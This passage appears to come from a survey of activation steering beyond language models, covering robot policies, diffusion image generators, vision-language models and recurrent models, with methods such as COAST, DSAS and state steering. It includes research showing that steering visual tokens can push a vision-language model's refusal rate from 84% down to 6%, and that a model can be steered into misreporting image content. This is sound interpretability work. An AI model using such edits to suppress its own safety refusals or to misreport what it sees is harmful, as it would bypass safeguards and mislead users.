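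On a physical UR10e arm, replay made π0.5 switch to the recorded task in 26 of 26 runs in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. Random vectors of the same length did so in 1 of 48 runs. Grant and colleagues then moved the recorded task's object 10 to 15 centimetres. The arm still went to the old position in all 50 trials, picking up the wrong block or closing on empty air. Like the cheese vector in the maze policy, these activations seem to represent a place more than an object. A steering vector built from demonstrations with the object always in one position could also represent that position more than the object.

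The language model seems to be the better place to change the policy's goal. In four of the five models, editing the language model's activations at the instruction's tokens made the policy choose the right task without any instruction, while random edits and edits from the wrong task did not. The exception was OpenVLA-OFT, which has no separate action expert.

### Averaging over action tokens

The usual method for images averages the activations over all tokens, but the tokens of an action sequence represent different moments of a movement. If one activation value is +2 while the gripper descends and −2 while it rises, the average is 0 and both instructions to the arm are lost. Grant and colleagues tested the effect of averaging by training sparse autoencoders on either individual action tokens or their average, then replacing the policy's activations with the reconstructions.

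With the average, π0.5's success rate was 3%, compared with 81% for individual tokens. For OpenVLA-OFT the rates were 7% and 80%. SmolVLA did about equally well either way (66% and 67%), GR00T slightly better with the average (83% and 80%), and X-VLA much better (80% and 51%). These results are more mixed than the general conclusion that averaging destroys information the actions need, for which Wulff and Cangelosi cite an earlier version of the study. OpenVLA-OFT's drop in success disappeared when Grant and colleagues wrote the reconstruction back as a change to the original activations instead of a replacement. They do not report the same recovery for π0.5.

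COAST also averages over action tokens, but only to compute its matrix. It then multiplies each token's own activation by that matrix. This preserves the differences between tokens, which may explain why COAST works on π0.5.

### Editing the movements instead

Some methods called steering do not change the policy's activations. Das and colleagues compared their method with residual action learning, which trains a small network to add a correction to the policy's output. With the same reward and training budget, residual action learning lowered the velocity error only to 0.269, and almost no quadrotor reached its goal safely. Another method, for policies that denoise their actions, learns which starting noise to use.

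*Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (Chan and Kao, 2026) edits the action tokens of the robot policy π0-FAST. The model represents each short movement as a sum of slow and fast waves and outputs the tokens for the slow waves first, so the early tokens determine the overall direction and the later ones add detail. When a user presses a key such as "left", the method converts that direction into tokens and inserts the first few into the sequence, and the model generates the rest.

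In a test with four blocks around a bowl, inserting one token made the arm pick the intended block in 38% of trials, and inserting two or four tokens did so in every trial. Longer insertions made the arm's path less direct. Inserting the same number of tokens later in the sequence influenced the choice of block much less.

Seven people then used the method on two household tasks. The success rate rose from 10.0% to 72.5% for putting a banana in a drawer and closing it, and from 16.7% to 93.8% for swapping objects. These gains are not comparable with COAST's, because a person corrected the steered robot's mistakes while the unsteered robot worked alone. The method requires a model that outputs movements as tokens, so it cannot steer π0.5 or GR00T.

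## Judging whether a language-model method will work in another architecture

The mean-difference recipe comes from language models and relies on five assumptions about how the model works. The table shows where each assumption holds for other kinds of model and gives a quick test for it.

| Assumption | Image generators | Vision-language models | Policies | Quick test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The output appears token by token | False for diffusion models, which rework the whole picture at every step; true for some unified models | True for the answer | True for OpenVLA and π0-FAST; false for π0.5 and GR00T, which denoise a whole movement | Steer only the first half of the generation, then only the second |
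| One position sums up the input | False: the prompt's effect is spread over many tokens and patches | Roughly true for the question, often false for the image | False for the Sokoban networks, which store a plan square by square | Steer one position, then all of them, at the same strength |
| One pass produces the output | False: up to 50 denoising steps, and two passes per step with guidance | True for each token | One pass per move in the game agents, but each move changes the next input | Reuse the first step's vector at every step and compare it with separate vectors |
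| Averaging over positions is harmless | True for styles and many objects, false for left and right | Risky if the concept belongs to one object in the image | False for the action tokens of π0.5 | Build the vector with and without averaging |
| One strength fits all inputs | False if unrelated prompts must stay unchanged | False: an image shifts the activation whether or not it is harmful | False if the right movement changes from moment to moment | Apply the strength that works to inputs without the concept |

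When a method fails a test in a new architecture, it usually needs a change in how it is applied rather than replacement by a different method. In Flux.1, for example, vectors taken from the first diffusion step worked at all later steps.

Testing more than one position is especially important when the information comes from an image. *Depth-Dependent Safety Geometry in Vision-Language Models* (2026) steered refusal in the part of a model that processes images. Adding a direction to all the visual tokens at layers 7 to 10 moved the refusal rate from 84% to between 6% and 96%, depending on the strength. Adding it only to the first ten image patches and the CLS token, which is meant to summarise the image, had a much smaller effect. Testing more than one strength also matters, because a strength of 1 raised the refusal rate to 94% while a strength of 4 lowered it to 6%.

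In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026), whether steering worked depended on which tokens were changed. The aim was to make GLM, a large language model with an added vision encoder, report a cat when shown a dog. Adding a "cat" direction to the image tokens put "cat" ahead of "dog" in 22 to 24 of 24 test cases, but adding it to the question's tokens did so in none. The same procedure changed at most one answer in 12 in three smaller models, although they also recognised the animals correctly, so a model's accuracy doesn't show whether it can be steered.

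### The same gate on text and on pictures

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, replaced the single strength with one that depends on the input, and tested the method on three language models and an image generator. The method, DSAS, adds a gate to any existing steering edit T:

t' = (1 − g(t)) · t + g(t) · T(t)

g(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ·t + b)))

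Here t is the activation of one token or image patch, and g(t) is a number between 0 and 1. If T adds a steering vector, T(t) = t + λv, the formula becomes t' = t + g(t)λv. With λv = (0, 2), a token at (2, 1) with a gate of 0.9 moves to (2, 2.8), and a token at (−2, 1) with a gate of 0.05 moves to (−2, 1.1).

θ and b come from a classifier at each layer, trained to distinguish source examples, which show the unwanted behaviour, from control examples, which should stay unchanged. For toxic language, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues used 32 sentences of each type. They averaged each sentence's activations over its tokens because they had no labels for which tokens made it toxic. Before training the classifier, they reduced the activations to five principal components, because with so few examples and so many numbers per activation, a classifier can separate the groups by chance. A third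 set of 32 examples, which show the wanted behaviour, helps determine the steering vector but is not used for the gate.

The table shows how toxic the models' continuations were. For each method, it uses the best setting that raised perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text) by no more than 5% and lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test by no more than 3%. CAST and MERA are earlier methods that also adapt steering to the input.

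| Model | Unsteered | Mean-difference vector | The same vector with DSAS | CAST | MERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (1.5B) | 25.5% | 13.7% | 8.6% | 11.5% | 13.2% |
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 18.5% | 4.5% | 3.5% | 14.1% | 4.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 29.4% | 14.2% | 9.8% | 11.1% | 15.3% |

The gate improved the mean-difference vector on all three models, though only slightly on Gemma, where the plain vector already worked well.

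For the image test, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues used DMD2, a U-Net diffusion model that makes a picture in one step. To avoid explicit images, they chose six harmless concepts (bananas, phones, castles, apples, astronauts and elephants) and steered the model to blur any picture that contained the chosen concept. For each concept, they wrote 32 prompts that mentioned it, 32 versions that asked for a blurred picture, and 32 unrelated control prompts. They added the mean-difference vector at the U-Net's normalisation layers, but only where the classifier's accuracy was above 75%.

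They then tested 16 new prompts related to the concept and 16 unrelated ones. They measured each picture's CLIP similarity to the phrase "A blurry image" and its similarity to the unsteered version. Stronger steering blurred both groups equally without the gate, but with the gate it made the related pictures much blurrier and changed the unrelated ones much less.

The experiment shows that the gate works in an image generator without any change to its formula, but it leaves some of the hardest problems untested. It used a one-step model, so it doesn't show whether the gate stays reliable over many denoising steps. The unrelated prompts were random sentences, so they don't test neighbouring concepts, which CASteer often damaged. The gate also usually failed to find the concept within a picture and blurred the image more generally. This may be because it was trained on averages, and the average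 for a banana picture also includes the table and the background.

A classifier that cannot separate the two groups gives values near 0.5 for every input, so DSAS steers them all at about half strength. Unrelated inputs then lose their protection without any obvious sign of failure. The accuracy threshold prevents this by leaving layers with inaccurate classifiers unsteered.

### Why two conditional methods were left out

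Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues did not run CAST or MERA on the image generator. CAST decides once, from the input, whether to steer, and they say it assumes a model that generates its output one token at a time. This limit comes more from CAST's design than from yes-or-no gates in general, since EquiSteer makes a yes-or-no decision for a whole picture at the first denoising step.

MERA fails for a different reason. It sets the steering strength by an activation's distance from the boundary between source and target examples, and assumes that the inputs to protect resemble the target. In the blur test, the target is a blurred banana and the inputs to protect are sharp pictures of other things, such as cars. These don't resemble the target, so MERA could steer them as well. The same problem arises in language models when the target is narrow, such as a set of refusals, and the model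 must still answer ordinary questions.

### Recurrent language models and a speech generator

A transformer can look back at the activations of all earlier tokens. A recurrent network instead compresses what it has read into a fixed-size list of numbers, called its state, which it updates at every token. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tested the language-model recipe on two recurrent designs, Mamba (a state-space model) and RWKV. They built mean-difference vectors for seven behaviours from multiple-choice questions and compared the results with those from transformers of similar size.

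The procedure worked without changes, and the middle layers responded most in every model. The effects were somewhat smaller than in the transformers. Among the smaller models, the largest change in the probability of a behaviour was 0.15 for Mamba and 0.20 for BTLM, a transformer pretrained on the same text. RWKV also responded less than Llama 2 to some vectors, but its responses followed the steering strength more consistently. The effects also varied by behaviour, and neither Mamba nor BTLM responded much to the vector for sycophancy.

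Paulo and colleagues also steered the state itself, with a mean-difference vector computed from states. An activation vector is normally added at every generated token, but a change to the state carries over to later tokens, so a single edit can be enough. If a network kept 90% of its state at each token, a change of 1 would still be about 0.35 ten tokens later. In one example, a single edit made before the reply, built from "Use French" and "Write in English", made RWKV tell its whole story in French. Steering the state and the activations together had only a slightly larger effect than steering one of them, probably because a change to the activations already alters the state.

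Work on less common architectures is more tentative. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) improved Mamba's performance by steering selected groups of activations, but leaves open whether the approach works in very large models. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven ways of choosing a steering direction in models that run the same layers repeatedly. Stronger edits changed the output more, but not in the intended way. The evaluations were small.

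LAION's *What is written in the activations* (2026) describes a failed attempt to steer MOSS, a speech generator. LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets and models, recorded the model's activations while it followed real recordings, then trained linear probes to read five properties from those activations. The probes worked, but adding their directions during generation destroyed the audio at every strength tested. Speech generators may be unusually fragile, or activations from real recordings may differ too much from those during generation. The probes may also have found directions that were good for reading the properties but bad for changing them.

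### Directions that read a concept without controlling it

DSAS uses one direction to detect a concept and another to change it. Using a classifier's direction for both purposes often fails. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) steered seven language models along directions that detected hallucination, at six strengths each, and corrected no answers. Some of these models are very small and may not have known the right answers, which a steering vector can't supply. Missing knowledge doesn't explain the failures in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026), which tried to change the colour that a model reported for an object. Vectors from probes succeeded in only 3.7% of attempts on two of the three models, while vectors based on average activations changed the reported colours in photographs.

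As with the Sokoban probes, part of the reason is that a classifier uses any information that helps it separate the groups. Suppose the first number in an activation is the concept plus the picture's brightness, and the second is the brightness alone. If the concept adds 1 to the first number, the mean difference is (1, 0). The classifier does better by subtracting the brightness, so its weights point along (1, −1). Adding those weights to an activation changes the brightness as well as the concept.

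The two directions are nearly the same when the groups are easy to separate. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared them for compassion and honesty in two language models. Their average cosine similarity was 0.98 or 0.99 for compassion, but only 0.80 for honesty in Qwen, where the groups overlapped more. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) suggests measuring how well the groups separate along the mean difference as a quick check, since behaviours with better separation were easier to steer. Separation along the direction that best distinguished the groups was a weaker guide, because it was about as large for behaviours that were much harder to steer.

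A direction can also fail because the later layers do little with it. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, split the effect of a small push v into three factors:

change in the concept's probability ≈ σ(Jv) × σ(r) × Corr(r, Jv)

J is the matrix of derivatives of the output scores with respect to the activation, so Jv is the change in each token's score. The list r has a 1 for each token that expresses the concept and a 0 for the others. The standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each token by its current probability.

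Suppose only "cat" and "dog" are possible, they are equally likely, and the push raises the score of "cat" by 0.2. Then σ(Jv) = 0.1, σ(r) = 0.5 and the correlation is 1, so the probability of "cat" rises by about 0.05.

- If the push raises both scores by 0.2, σ(Jv) is 0 and nothing changes. Shafran and Geva call this factor capacity.
- If "cat" starts with a probability of only 0.01, the same push adds about 0.002. Both σ(Jv) and σ(r) fall to about a fifth of their earlier values. Shafran and Geva call σ(r) responsiveness.
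- If the push raises "dog" instead, the correlation, or alignment, is −1 and "cat" becomes less likely.

They measured these factors for 50 concepts in four language models. Low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84%, low responsiveness reduced it by 95%, and low alignment could reverse it. The output was sensitive to only a part of the activation space equivalent to about 1% of its dimensions, and that part changed with the context. Mean-difference vectors had 90% more capacity than random directions, and probe directions had 38% more.

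Responsiveness may explain a result in *TRAPSBench* (2026), which tests whether vision-language models abstain when the evidence is missing. Steering Qwen3-VL toward abstention raised its abstention rate on control questions from 11% to 54% under a prompt with extra guidance, but only from 0% to 1% under the standard prompt. Directions recorded under the two prompts worked about equally well, so the directions don't explain the difference. Under the standard prompt, abstaining may have been too unlikely for steering of that strength to have much effect.

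The layer where a concept is easiest to detect is also not always the best layer to steer. In the refusal experiment on visual tokens, layers 18 to 20 separated the groups clearly, yet steering there left the refusal rate near its original 84%. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) studied emotion in three models that accept text, audio and images. In Qwen2.5-Omni, probes trained on audio or images transferred best to text at the last of its 28 layers. Adding a "joy" vector there raised the measured joy of the model's text by 0.02, the same as a random vector, while adding vectors at four middle layers raised it by 0.55.

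The reported 26-fold gap compares four steered layers with one. Steering layer 18 alone gave 0.15, with a 95% interval from just below 0 to 0.31 on 30 prompts, so the advantage of a single middle layer is much smaller and less certain. Across the three models, the best layers for steering were between 48% and 74% of the way through the network, while the best layers for reading ranged from 29% to 100%. Middle layers are therefore a sensible place to start a search, regardless of probe accuracy.

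Later layers can also undo an edit. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) removed a direction that detected hallucination with about 80% accuracy, but the model rebuilt the signal within two or three steps and still hallucinated.

Probe directions sometimes work for steering. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) steered small models with probe weights trained on averaged activations, and the models' descriptions of road scenes could change as expected. Steering may also be worth trying at a layer where a concept seems unreadable. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, mean-difference vectors from example tasks often steered language models at layers where applying the model's final matrix did not reveal the answer. The answer was readable but not steerable in only 3 of 72 combinations of task and model.

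The mean difference is not always the better choice either. In the GLM experiment, using the mean difference between the animals changed at most one of the 24 cases. The directions that worked came from the derivatives of the model's output, which take the later layers into account. Shafran and Geva used the same kind of information to improve probes by restricting each one to the high-capacity part of the activation space. This improved steering by 17% to 118% and lowered detection accuracy by only 3%.

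Their formula needs a probability for each possible output, so it applies directly to vision-language models and to policies that choose among a few actions, such as the maze policy. A diffusion model or a robot policy like π0.5 outputs continuous values, so an experimenter would first have to choose a measure of the concept in the picture or movement and compute that measure's derivatives.
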